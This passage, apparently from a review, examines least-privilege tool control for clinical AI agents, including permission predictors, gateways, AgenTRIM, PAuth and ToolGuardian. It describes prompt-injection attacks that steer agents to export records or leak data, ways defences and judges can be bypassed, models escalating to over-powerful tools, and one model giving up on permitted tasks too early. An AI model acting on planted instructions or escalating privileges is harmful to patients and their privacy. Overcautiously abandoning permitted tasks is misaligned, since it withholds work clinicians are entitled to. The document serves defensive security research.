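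The main classifier is RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained to give each of the 15 permissions a score between 0 and 1. Training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor. The software grants a permission if its score passes a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. In the standard setting, the thresholds are 0.7 for high risk, 0.5 for medium and 0.3 for low. Noyan compared RoBERTa-large with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, which had no special training and got only a description of the permissions and six examples.

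Counting over-grants treats an unneeded calendar lookup and an unneeded database as equally bad. Noyan's severity-weighted delta corrects for this by giving high-risk permissions a weight of 3, medium-risk ones 2 and low-risk ones 1:

delta = total weight of all permissions granted but not needed ÷ number of requests

Suppose the first of two requests gets exactly the permissions it needs, and the second gets one unneeded high-risk permission and one unneeded low-risk one. The total weight is 4 and the delta is 2. A classifier that grants nothing has a perfect delta of 0, so the delta means little without the under-grants.

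| Measure, standard setting | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with an under-grant | 21% | 11% |
| Requests with an over-grant | 23% | 42% |
| Severity-weighted delta | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| F1 score | 0.881 | 0.886 |

The F1 scores are nearly the same, but the models make very different errors. RoBERTa-large left about one request in five without a permission it needed, twice as many as Haiku. Haiku gave unneeded permissions to almost half of the requests. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large for security, arguing that unneeded permissions give an attacker something to use, while missing ones only interfere with the work.

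### No threshold met the standard

Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that the system should be allowed to block calls in a real company only if under-grants affected fewer than 10 per cent of requests and precision was at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of grants that were needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. Noyan then tried six threshold settings on each classifier. Where the table gives three thresholds, they apply to high-, medium- and low-risk permissions in that order.

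| Thresholds | RoBERTa-large under-grants | RoBERTa-large precision | Haiku under-grants | Haiku precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.941 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.915 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 21% | 0.897 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.5 for all | 22% | 0.898 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 18% | 0.885 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.832 | 10% | 0.697 |

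None of the twelve results meets the standard, and none gets under-grants below 10 per cent. Haiku at its loosest setting comes closest, with exactly 10 per cent and a precision of 0.697. Only two results, both from RoBERTa-large, reach a precision of 0.90, and in those at least 21 per cent of requests lack a permission. With 100 test requests, the true rate could easily be slightly below the limit when the measured rate is 10 or 11 per cent, but Haiku's precision would still be too low.

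Noyan also tried moving one permission, `email_send_external`, from the classifier to a fixed allowlist. This raised precision to 0.940 and cut under-grants from 21 to 18 per cent, still nearly double the limit.

`database_read` alone accounted for 34 per cent of the over-grants' total weight, because that one permission covers both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier, which fits the advice to split broad clinical tools before labelling them. That conclusion is less convincing for the under-grants, because they were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions and there is no single one to split or fix.

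### How much access each layer removed

Noyan also measured how much of the attack surface each layer removes. An agent with all 15 permissions has a total weight of 31, and the measure is the share of that weight a layer removes, averaged over the test requests.

The role ceiling alone removed 27.9 per cent. RoBERTa-large alone, at the 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 setting, removed 84.2 per cent, and the two together removed 84.4 per cent. The gap between 27.9 and 84.4 per cent is good evidence that roles are too coarse, at least in this company.

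The measure counts every permission removed, including those the request needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100 per cent. For example, the ceiling's extra 0.2 points came from two requests where the ceiling removed a permission the classifier had rightly granted, which raised under-grants from 21 to 23 per cent.

For the same reason, 84.4 per cent is closer to the best possible result than it looks. The classifier left about 4.9 points per request, and only 0.53 of those were unneeded, so a perfect predictor would have removed at most about 86 per cent.

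The prohibition rules removed no further access, because the classifier had never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then applied the rules directly to the role ceilings, as if an attacker had got past the classifier. They removed 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the access in three departments, but also blocked 6 to 31 per cent of their legitimate requests.

The blocking happened because a role ceiling usually contains both tools in a forbidden pair, whether or not the request uses both. Suppose a hospital's rule removes `message_patient` whenever `read_notes` is also available. Applying this rule to a ceiling that includes both would stop the agent from ever sending a test result, although that task doesn't need the notes. Noyan suggests applying such rules to the calls the agent makes instead, but did not test this.

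### Writing a policy for each request

A list of tools can't stop the agent from using a permitted tool on the wrong patient. Two research systems also use the request to set limits on the tools' arguments.

The first is Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built for an agent that manages files and email. When a request arrives, a language model writes a policy for it, with three parts for each tool: whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and a reason in plain language. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed `send_email` only from the user, to addresses at work, with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbade `delete_email`. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy, so planted text can't talk the checker round. (Noyan describes Conseca as writing a policy for every attempted action, but it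 writes one per request.)

The model that writes the policy receives only the request, the tool documentation and whatever context the developer chooses to trust. In the prototype, that context included email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the text of emails. More context improves the policy but gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction. A hospital would face the same tradeoff. A flag for kidney disease would help the model decide whether to permit `read_labs`, but if the flag came from another hospital's record, the hospital would have to consider whether to trust it.

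Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented tasks. Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, but that policy failed to stop inappropriate actions. A fixed policy that blocked all changes stopped them, but the agent completed no tasks. The researchers also planted one email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. These results are promising, but the test was small and used an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

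That exception is also the method's main weakness. If the request is to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, the policy writer can't predict the right actions without reading the email. A request to "follow the plan in yesterday's cardiology note" would be just as hard to write a policy for. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that an agent under an attacker's control could work out what the policy is likely to allow, then reach a harmful result through steps that each look innocent. It also objects that Conseca's guarantees assume a trustworthy policy writer, although that writer is a language model.

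The second system, PAuth, goes further. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from OAuth, the common standard for letting one online service act on a person's account with another. OAuth can give an agent permission to make transfers, but it can't easily limit that permission to "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance", because the amount depends on a balance nobody has looked up yet.

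PAuth sends the user's request to every server involved. Each server uses a language model to translate the request into the exact call it should receive, with unknown values left as formulas. In one example, the expected transfer amount is the Citi balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it returns so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, a $100 transfer to the right account goes through, but a $101 transfer goes to the user for approval, as does any other call that doesn't match.

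In testing, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 hostile calls. But Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully and that each server's model translates it correctly. They expect translation mistakes to mostly cause unnecessary approval requests, because the system denies anything it doesn't recognise.

For the clarithromycin question, this design could require that `read_medications` runs for this patient and that `check_interactions receives the list it returned. That would catch the wrong-patient attack, but it would mean sending the clinician's question to every system involved, each with its own language model. Many reasonable clinical requests, such as "Is there anything here I should worry about?", also don't imply an exact sequence of calls, so there is no formula to derive from them.

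In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), people rather than a predictor write and review the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model can't extend them. A hospital could combine the two approaches by having the predictor choose from allowlists that clinicians have reviewed. If the predictor chose wrongly, the agent would still get a combination of tools that someone had approved, but it might lack one it needs.

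### What carries over to clinical requests

The argument for predicting early should hold in a hospital. A clinician's question exists as text before the agent opens anything, and an agent with 10 or 17 tools has a catalogue about the size of those in AgentDojo and Noyan's study. But clinicians paste text into their questions, and if that text includes a paragraph from a referral letter, the predictor reads text from outside the hospital. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too many tools if given a poisoned description, and tested it only on legitimate requests.

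Error rates could well be higher in clinical use than Noyan's, because clinicians write short questions that depend on what is on the screen, and what they need next often depends on a result. Even at Noyan's rates, a clinician who asks 20 questions in a shift would encounter about two under-grants with Haiku and four with RoBERTa-large.

Noyan's preference for granting too few permissions rather than too many also needs rethinking. In an office, a missing permission delays the work, but a clinical agent that can't open the laboratory results might answer without them and might be wrong. Thresholds that vary with risk still make sense, but `read_labs` exposes private data and is often essential, so a hospital can't set that tool's threshold on security grounds alone.

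In office benchmarks, Shavit found that exempting any tool that only reads the user's own data from the allowlist cut the share of legitimate tasks with a blocked call from 16.2 to 8.8 per cent. The exemption did not raise the success rate of attacks at the harmful step, which was nearly always a write or an outside call. In a hospital, however, reading a patient's notes unnecessarily is itself harmful, so the exemption would suit only the reference tools.

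Where the predictor runs also matters more when questions contain patient details, because using Haiku means sending each question to an outside company. A hospital can run RoBERTa-large on its own computers. Noyan's version reads at most 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words, which is enough for most questions but not for one that includes a pasted letter.

A hospital that wants to use a predictor would need its own test set of real questions, each labeled with the tools clinicians say it needs. It should keep at least one department out of the training data. Noyan trained and tested the classifier on the same six departments, so the results can't show whether it learned which tools a request needs or only which tools each department usually gets. Until the hospital has results from this test, it can run the predictor in observe-only mode.

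## Enforcing the baseline when the agent calls a tool

A system can enforce the baseline in four places: the prompt, the tool definitions the model receives, a gateway between the model and the tools, and the credentials that give access to the hospital's systems. A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it, while withholding a credential blocks access almost regardless of what the model does. Almost all the measurements come from simulated tasks, mostly outside medicine. Two papers describe designs for the health sector, but one design has not been built and the other is for agents that don't advise clinicians.

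### Four places to stop a call

The easiest method is to instruct the model in the prompt to use only `read_medications` and `check_interactions`. The model will often follow this instruction, but nothing blocks the call if it doesn't. Planted text enters the same context as the hospital's instruction, and the model can't reliably distinguish which of the two has authority. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) therefore ranks prompt rules as the most brittle of four layers of defence. In OpenClaw, the agent framework Maiti uses, the agent can also edit the files that contain its operating instructions, so those files would be a poor place to keep an allowlist.

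The software can instead hide the other eight tools by leaving them out of the definitions it sends. This makes the model much less likely to call them, but models sometimes write calls to tools that aren't in the definitions. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) saw a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, do this in 96 of 544 simulated scenarios, often after a first tool had failed. If planted text supplies the name `export_record` and the program runs any function whose name it recognises, the model can still use the hidden tool.

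Hiding tools also makes it harder to notice that the baseline is too short. An agent that can't see `read_labs` may answer without the lab results, and the log will contain no out-of-baseline call.

A gateway is a program that every tool call has to pass through. It refuses any call outside the baseline, whether it came from a mistake or an attacker. The model can still misuse an allowed tool, for example by reading the wrong patient's medication list, unless the gateway also checks the call's arguments. The gateway also has to be the only way to reach the record system, because an agent that can run shell commands and has a password for that system can bypass the gateway.

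In Maiti's design, a separate program called a proxy holds the keys to outside services. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but can still send any request the proxy accepts. The proxy can limit the destination, size and rate of requests, but if a key gives access to prescriptions for a whole ward, the agent can still access the wrong patient's. This method therefore works best as a second safeguard behind a gateway.

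### One call through a gateway

In the clarithromycin example, the agent's first call is to `read_medications`, with a patient number and a request for every available field. A gateway could handle it in five steps:

1. Identify the task. The call arrives with a session number. The gateway looks this up in its own records and finds the clinician, the patient whose chart is open and the current task, which is an interaction check. It takes none of this from the model's text, which an attacker may have influenced.
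2. Check the tool. `read_medications` is in the baseline and under the role ceiling, so the call continues. A call to `export_record` would stop here.
3. Check the arguments. The patient number has to match the open chart. A safer version removes the number from the tool's arguments and has the gateway fill it in. The gateway also cuts the requested fields down to drug names and doses, leaving out the free-text comments.
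4. Execute or refuse. The gateway adds the credential, runs the function and returns only the permitted fields. If a check fails, it returns an error instead, and a separate policy determines what happens next.
5. Log the call. The entry records the session, tool, arguments and decision, for refused calls as well as completed ones. Because it contains patient data, the log needs access limits of its own.

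The agent's second call passes the drug list to `check_interactions`. Suppose the model leaves out warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect clarithromycin can dangerously increase. The call uses the right tool for the right patient, so it passes the gateway's permission check, which limits what the agent can reach but doesn't test whether its work is correct. The clinician then gets a falsely reassuring answer. To catch the omission, the gateway would have to compare the list with what `read_medications` returned a moment earlier.

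### AgenTRIM's rule for each step

AgenTRIM, by Betser and colleagues, uses an extractor to build a tool inventory before deployment. While the agent works, another component selects at each step which tools to expose, based on those the agent has just proposed rather than a fixed list for the task.

Let L be the set of low-risk tools, H the set of high-risk tools, and S the set of tools the agent proposes at this step. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The exposed set T is then:

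- T = L, if S ⊆ L
- T = S, if S ⊆ H
- T = L, if S contains tools of both kinds

A low-risk call runs if its tool is in T. A high-risk call also needs approval from a judge, a second language model.

The judge receives the proposed call and a short summary of the task, but not the agent's reasoning, so planted text that has misled the agent doesn't automatically mislead the judge. The summary starts as the user's request. After each step, a language model rewrites it using the request, the calls that have run and their results. Planted text in those results can therefore still reach the judge through the summary.

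Suppose a clinician asks the agent to send a patient her test result, and the agent proposes `read_labs` and `message_patient` in the same step. This is a mixed proposal, so only the low-risk tools are available and the message has to wait. After `read_labs` returns the result, the agent proposes `message_patient` alone. It is then the only tool exposed, and the judge checks the message against the summary.

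If planted text makes the agent propose only `export_record`, the rule still exposes that tool, because it exposes any high-risk tool the agent proposes alone. Only the judge can then stop the call. A hospital could avoid relying on the judge here by applying the rule to the task's baseline instead of the whole inventory, so that the call to `export_record` would fail before reaching the judge. Betser and colleagues did not test that combination.

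### What AgenTRIM achieved and what it cost

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has no clinical tasks, alongside the benchmark's own defences, including the tool filter. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success, all suites | Attack success, Slack suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% | 56.4% |
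| Tool filter | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% | 29.5% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% | 12.7% |

AgenTRIM has the lowest overall attack success rate and keeps far more utility than the filter. But in the Slack suite, attacks succeeded about three times as often against AgenTRIM as against the filter. Most of its failures came from the planted instruction to visit a website, because the default labels leave every reading tool available. For a hospital, this weakness matters more than the overall average. If patient data were labeled high-risk, the judge would also check calls that read it, which would add delay.

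AgenTRIM also reduced attack success on two other models, from 35.9 to 2.9 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and from 49.2 to 4.3 per cent on Llama-3.3-70B. Utility without an attack hardly changed, while utility under attack rose from 43.6 to 59.5 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and from 41.0 to 63.6 per cent on Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o was the judge in both cases, so a hospital running a smaller model on its own computers might not get the same protection if its judge were equally small. Removing either the judge or the running summary made attacks more successful, and removing the summary also reduced utility significantly.

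Betser and colleagues report that the protected agent takes about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected one and costs about twice as much. Their average times per task, 8.84 seconds with protection and 4.92 without, give a ratio of 1.8. Four extra seconds is probably tolerable for a medication question, but the delay could grow with the number of steps.

Betser and colleagues also claim the best results among recent defences against prompt injection, including CaMeL, MELON, Progent and AgentArmor. This claim is weaker than their comparison with the tool filter, because they ran the tool filter and their own defence under the same conditions but took the other defences' figures from papers with different set-ups. The unprotected agent had an attack success rate of 39.9 per cent in the Progent results and 51 per cent in the MELON results, compared with 24.3 per cent here. CaMeL had no GPT results.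 Betser and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with these defences is approximate. They ran MELON themselves and got slightly lower results than its paper reports, but used the published ones.

### Policy languages

A language model acting as judge may rule differently on two similar calls, and it can be hard to find out why. A policy language avoids this by letting people write rules that ordinary code applies the same way every time.

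Parkinson and colleagues briefly describe two such systems. Progent expresses privilege policies on individual tool calls. In a hospital, such a policy could allow `read_medications` only when the patient number matches the open chart. MiniScope derives a hierarchy of permissions and uses it to limit the agent's authority to what the task requires. In such a hierarchy, permission to read a patient's whole record would sit above permission to read her medication list, and the software would select the lowest level that covers the task. Both systems sit outside the model, so their limits hold whatever tool calls the model makes.

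Someone still has to write the rules or check the ones that software derives. But a wrong rule causes the same error every time, so it is easier to find in the logs than a judge's occasional mistake.

### When every call is allowed but the sequence leaks data

Checking each tool call separately can miss a data leak that requires two calls. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of network access, which is fine for a weather query but unsafe after the agent has read sensitive data.

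The ten-tool agent could leak data in the same way while comparing a patient's treatment with a guideline. That task needs `read_notes` and `search_guidelines`. If `search_guidelines` sends its queries to an outside website, the agent could read a psychiatric history and then include part of it in a query. Both tools are in the baseline, and both calls concern the right patient.

ToolGuardian handles this with Answer Set Programming, a language in which people write facts and rules and a program called a solver works out what follows from them. One of its example rules reads:

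`deny(Tool) :- capability(Tool, shell_exec), network_access(Tool).`

The system should deny a tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network. ToolGuardian applies rules when deciding whether to admit a tool and again when the agent tries to use it. The rules applied at use can also depend on the task and on what other tools have done in the same workflow.

A hospital's version might refuse any call that sends data outside the hospital once an earlier call has returned patient data. That rule would block the agent from sending a patient her test result, because the agent has to read the result before sending it. The rule therefore needs an exception for that task, with that patient as the only allowed recipient. ToolGuardian checks the actual calls, as Noyan suggested for prohibition rules, but exceptions are still needed.

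Even with exceptions, a rule based only on which tools have run, and not on what the agent is sending, would block a harmless search for "clarithromycin dose in kidney disease" just because the agent had already opened the notes. One solution is to search a copy of the guidelines kept inside the hospital. Another is to let the agent choose search terms only from a fixed list of drugs and conditions, though even a diagnosis can be sensitive if the outside site can link it to a patient.

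Ravindran and Deochake tested the run-time rules on 20 non-clinical scenarios, some with a single call and some with a chain of calls. The rules classified all 20 correctly, but so did a hand-written scoring program and a language model given the same facts, so the test can't show which method is best. It does support checking sequences of calls, because removing the rules on combinations of calls and on whether a tool behaves as declared substantially reduced performance.

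They also tested whether the rules could detect malicious tools before admission. Eight of the 16 tools had harmful code behind an unchanged description. The rules were right 88 per cent of the time when they used the description, a trace of system activity and the effects of a trial run. Adding source code analysis exposed more risky behaviour, but it also made the rules reject more tools that were powerful but harmless. A gateway that checks only names and arguments would miss a malicious version of `check_interactions` that quietly copies each drug list elsewhere.

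### A design for surgical monitoring

Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, propose six agents that follow heart and lung surgery patients from consent to rehabilitation. One predicts deterioration after surgery, for example, and another plans discharge. Three layers control their tools:

- The first layer gives each tool a scope (read, write or escalate) and a minimum level of authority. An agent may use some tools freely, while others need a clinician's approval.
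- The second gives each agent a fixed list of tools, which nobody can change while the system is running.
- The third is a safety filter that checks every call against the agent's limits before it runs. It rejects calls that exceed them and records the attempt in a log that the system can add to but not alter.

Some actions, including changing the patient's record and assigning a bed, always need a clinician's digital signature. The safety filter enforces this requirement regardless of any justification the model generates.

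This structure is sensible, but its lists are closer to upper limits for each role than to baselines for each task, because each agent keeps the same tools for every question in its phase of care. All six agents can call `FHIR_patient_read`, which returns diagnoses, observations and prescriptions for whatever patient number it receives. The design specifies no check that the number belongs to the patient the agent is working on.

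Nobody has run the system. Pylarinou and colleagues describe their scenarios as design-level illustrations and estimate response times from other published figures. They plan to test the deterioration agent on records from 94 patients before any clinical pilot.

In their written design, Pylarinou and colleagues describe the discharge agent as calling `RAG_retrieve`, which looks up medical evidence, but they leave that function off the agent's allowlist, so under their own rules the second layer would reject the call. They also require a clinician's signature every time an agent writes an observation to the record, yet give logging a routine observation as an example of an action that needs no confirmation. Running the software on a few invented patients would probably expose both problems. Hospitals that write allowlists by hand will probably have similar problems.

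### A fleet of nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti's paper describes the other health-sector design, which comes from a healthcare technology company with nine agents in production. The company's subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. Maiti is a vice-president at Commure, a health technology company, and chief executive of nFactor Technologies. The agents do research and development, operations and security auditing, not decision support, so the paper provides evidence about running agents in the sector but little evidence about clinical questions.

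The full design has four layers:

- A sandbox separates each agent from the machine it runs on and from other agents.
- A proxy holds the credentials.
- A network policy limits each type of agent to a short list of outside addresses.
- Prompt rules tell the model to treat tool results and quoted text as untrusted.

The network policy allowlists destinations rather than tools. It would stop an agent from sending data to an attacker's website, even if the agent had bypassed the gateway. But the research agents are allowed to contact GitHub, a code-sharing service, so planted text could still lead one of them to post data there.

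Maiti's abstract describes the four layers as implemented, but the body of the paper calls the full architecture a migration target. The latest documented version of the machines, from 9 March 2026, had prompt rules, a firewall and some filtering of internet addresses, but it still kept credentials in files and had no sandbox or per-agent list of destinations. Maiti also refers to 90 days of deployment, although the dated steps run from 3 February to 11 March, about five weeks.

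The most useful evidence is the audit on 11 March, in which another AI agent searched the machines for exposed secrets. It found 12 credentials in one machine's start-up file, and four high-severity problems across three of the nine machines. Maiti reports that the company fixed all four the same day, while several medium-severity problems stayed open. Copies of keys in files like these would have let an agent bypass any tool gateway, so a hospital should check for exposed keys before relying on a gateway.

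Maiti also matches the defences to 11 cases from an earlier study in which researchers attacked or misled OpenClaw agents, and counts nine as directly addressed. Maiti made this comparison on paper and does not report repeating the attacks against the finished design. No outside group has checked the results.

### How agents choose among permitted tools

A gateway can't stop an agent from picking an unnecessarily powerful tool if the baseline includes it. Suppose a hospital's baseline contains both `read_medications` and a tool that opens the complete record. If `read_medications` times out, the agent might open the complete record instead of trying again.

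*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of choice, with 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields. Each scenario has six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, and any of them can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. The agent makes an over-privileged selection if it uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

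Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Tool failures made it much more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but chose one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. In the 65 healthcare scenarios, the rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The tasks were invented and the tools simulated, so the results are weak clinical evidence at best.

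Parkinson and colleagues used the same scenarios to test whether telling the model about privilege helps. They tried instructing it to prefer the least powerful tool that was sufficient and to retry at the same level after a failure. They also tried labeling each tool's description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Of the eight models, Qwen3.5-397B showed the largest gain from labels alone.

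| Information given to Qwen3.5-397B | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels cut early use of powerful tools by 19.3 percentage points, but overall use by only about 4 points. With labels, the model usually tried all three ordinary tools first, got an error from each, and then used a powerful one. Retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The instruction prevented more escalation than the labels did, probably because it told the model to retry.

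The improvement came from the privilege information itself, since labels giving an irrelevant response time didn't reduce early use on any model and increased it on some. In the healthcare scenarios, privilege labels lowered the average rate of early use across the eight models from 24 to 14 per cent. Replacing 30 per cent of the label values with random numbers kept most of the benefit on the two models Parkinson and colleagues tested, so a hospital's labels needn't be perfect. But they need to come from the hospital, because an outside supplier could label a dangerous tool as harmless.

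An agent can also be too cautious. Without extra information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever used a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9 per cent of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised completion to 32.0 per cent. For a clinician, a report that the medication list is unavailable is much better than an unnecessary search of the whole record, but it would be better still if the agent tried the list again.

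Training can change tool choice more deeply. Yang and colleagues first trained models on worked examples of careful tool choice, then on simulated tasks. The reward was highest for finishing with ordinary tools and lowest for using a powerful tool without trying ordinary ones first. Over-privileged selection by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, with almost no loss on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use. General safety training made Qwen2.5-7B much better at refusing harmful requests, but its over-privileged selection rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

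The training and test scenarios shared the same design, though none appeared in both sets, so the improvement may be smaller with real hospital tools. Even in the test, the trained Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool too early in more than a quarter of scenarios. If `read_medications` is enough for a task, the hospital should still leave the complete-record tool out of the baseline.

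## Follow-up requests that need tools outside the first baseline

The gateway enforces a baseline based on the clinician's first question. After the agent answers her question about clarithromycin, she may make a follow-up request that needs different tools. The hospital therefore needs a rule for updating the baseline during a conversation, and that rule must remain secure even after the agent has read data that an attacker could have written.

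Tests of clinical agents show how many tools and steps clinical tasks take, but the main tests include no follow-up questions. Tests in which the user's request changes cover airline bookings, shopping and other non-clinical work. No published study appears to have counted out-of-baseline calls in a deployed clinical system, so the share of real clinical conversations that need tools outside their first baseline is unknown.

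### Why clinical conversations cross task boundaries

Clinicians often ask for several things at once. "Can she have clarithromycin, and how much?" requires an interaction check and a dose calculation, which are separate tasks in the hand-written list. Software that matches each question to a single task will omit the tools for the other.

A tool's result can also create a need for another tool, as the interaction warning about kidney function did. AgentDojo's tool filter failed on tasks of this kind.

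Short follow-up requests are also hard to scope. "What about her kidneys?" changes the task for the same patient, so the tool list may no longer fit. "What about the man in bed 4?" needs the same tools, but the gateway has to check for a different patient number. "Also let her know" needs `message_patient`, though nothing in the wording marks it as a bigger step than the previous question. Clinicians also withdraw requests ("leave the message, I'll ring her"), and a baseline that only grows can't reflect that.

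Even a complete question may not show which tools it needs. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) contains 107 clinical tasks about scans, slides and reports for agents to solve with five tools. Annotators removed hints about procedure so that the questions would sound like real clinical requests. One draft told the agent to locate two veins on a CT image and check each for a clot, while the final version asks only what type of venous thrombosis is present. The best of 18 models answered 31.5 per cent of the tasks correctly when it chose its own tools. Telling models which tool to use next raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points. The tasks are single requests rather than conversations, but the results suggest that a predictor would also struggle to infer the necessary tools from a clinician's wording.

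### How many tools and steps clinical tasks take

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist reads the record and replies. The agent works on a FHIR test server that holds altered copies of real patients' records. Of its 14 tools, nine search the record, four create prescriptions, orders for tests or referrals, appointments, or messages, and one writes files.

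The tasks take 27 tool calls on average. In one, a woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of adrenal hormones, has written to say she feels worse. The agent must review her history and drugs, judge whether her hormone replacement is adequate, and write a plan with tests and referrals. Claude Opus 4.6 began with six search tools, covering her personal details, diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results, vital signs and social history. It then went back for individual results and looked for clinical notes.

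The agent misread the type of adrenal insufficiency. It also included an urgent cardiology referral in its plan but never created the order. Liu and colleagues compared two models in detail, and in both, planning an action without creating the order was the main way the agent failed to carry it out. An agent whose baseline lacked the order tool could produce the same plan, so a hospital that finds plans without orders should check the baseline before attributing the failure to the model.

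GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46 per cent of the tasks with about 42 calls per task. On the tasks where it beat Opus 4.6, it made noticeably more calls, and Liu and colleagues suggest that reading more of the record kept its answers closer to the data. If so, a baseline that restricts reading too tightly could make the answers worse. But Kimi-K2.6 made as many calls as GPT-5.5 and completed only 17 per cent of the tasks, so more calls don't guarantee better work. Every model had all 14 tools throughout, so the benchmark doesn't show how few tools would have been enough.

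In *CAREAgent*, Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only two tools for writing hospital orders, one that searches guidelines and textbooks and one that calculates clinical scores. The agent assesses the patient, works out the diagnosis and its severity, generates orders, and then ranks them by urgency. No case in the two main benchmarks took more than nine tool calls. Cases with two or three calls scored best, with an F1 of 30.4 per cent on one benchmark, compared with 5.3 per cent for cases with four to nine. Harder patients probably prompt more calls, so the extra calls may not have caused the drop.

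The two-tool baseline is broad because the scoring tool alone covers kidney function, chest pain, the severity of pneumonia and the risk of a clot in the lungs. A clinician could ask about all four without leaving the baseline. How often follow-up requests need new tools therefore depends partly on how finely a hospital divides its tools. Splitting broad tools makes a baseline more protective, but more follow-up requests will fall outside it.

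Both tests are clinical, but neither includes a conversation. PhysicianBench gives the agent only one instruction, and Liu and colleagues list interaction with a simulated physician as future work. CAREAgent works from patient records alone.

### The clarithromycin conversation continues

Suppose the clinician has her answer about interactions and asks two more things.

| Turn | What she types | New tools needed | Baseline if tools accumulate | Baseline if each turn replaces the last |
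|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Can she take clarithromycin with her current drugs?" | `read_medications`, `check_interactions` | 2 tools | 2 tools |
| 2 | "Is the dose right for her kidneys?" | `read_labs`, `calculate_dose` | 4 tools | 2 tools |
| 3 | "Draft that and let her know." | `draft_order`, `message_patient` | 6 tools | 2 tools |

In the table, we assume the agent still has the medication list in its context at turn 2 and doesn't need to fetch it again. By the end of the conversation, it has used six of the ten tools, all except `read_notes`, `read_imaging_reports`, `search_guidelines` and `export_record`.

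A hospital could handle turns 2 and 3 by keeping the first baseline, adding tools at each turn, replacing the baseline at each turn, or tying the tools to stages of a workflow.

### Keeping the first baseline

Noyan's design computes the permissions once, when somebody assigns the work. This suits a job that ends with its first answer.

In the clarithromycin conversation, the gateway would block `read_labs` at turn 2, and the clinician would have to start a new task. That is tolerable if starting one takes a click and carries over the medication list. If she has to repeat herself, she will probably learn to always pick the broadest task on the menu, and the hospital will end up with larger baselines than it intended.

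### Adding tools at each turn

Under this rule, the software predicts which tools each new message needs and adds them to the list. Tools the clinician used earlier stay on the list, so she can go back to an earlier question.

The drawback is that the list only grows. A long conversation about a complicated patient would bring it close to the role ceiling, which would return the hospital to role-based access. The combination of tools also matters. The first baseline avoided pairing reading with sending, but from turn 3 on, the agent can read her laboratory results and send messages.

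An add-only rule also causes problems when a clinician withdraws a request. If the clinician types "leave the message, I'll ring her", `message_patient` stays available, and only the agent's understanding of the sentence prevents a message from going out. Agents aren't very reliable at this. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary test tasks into dialogues in which the user revises or withdraws requests. Across 627 non-clinical cases, the mean task score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of outdated requests in the dialogues increased. Telling the models exactly what the user finally wanted helped, but they still did worse than when they received the final task in a single message. A rule that adds tools therefore also needs to remove them when the clinician withdraws the request.

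### Replacing the baseline at each turn

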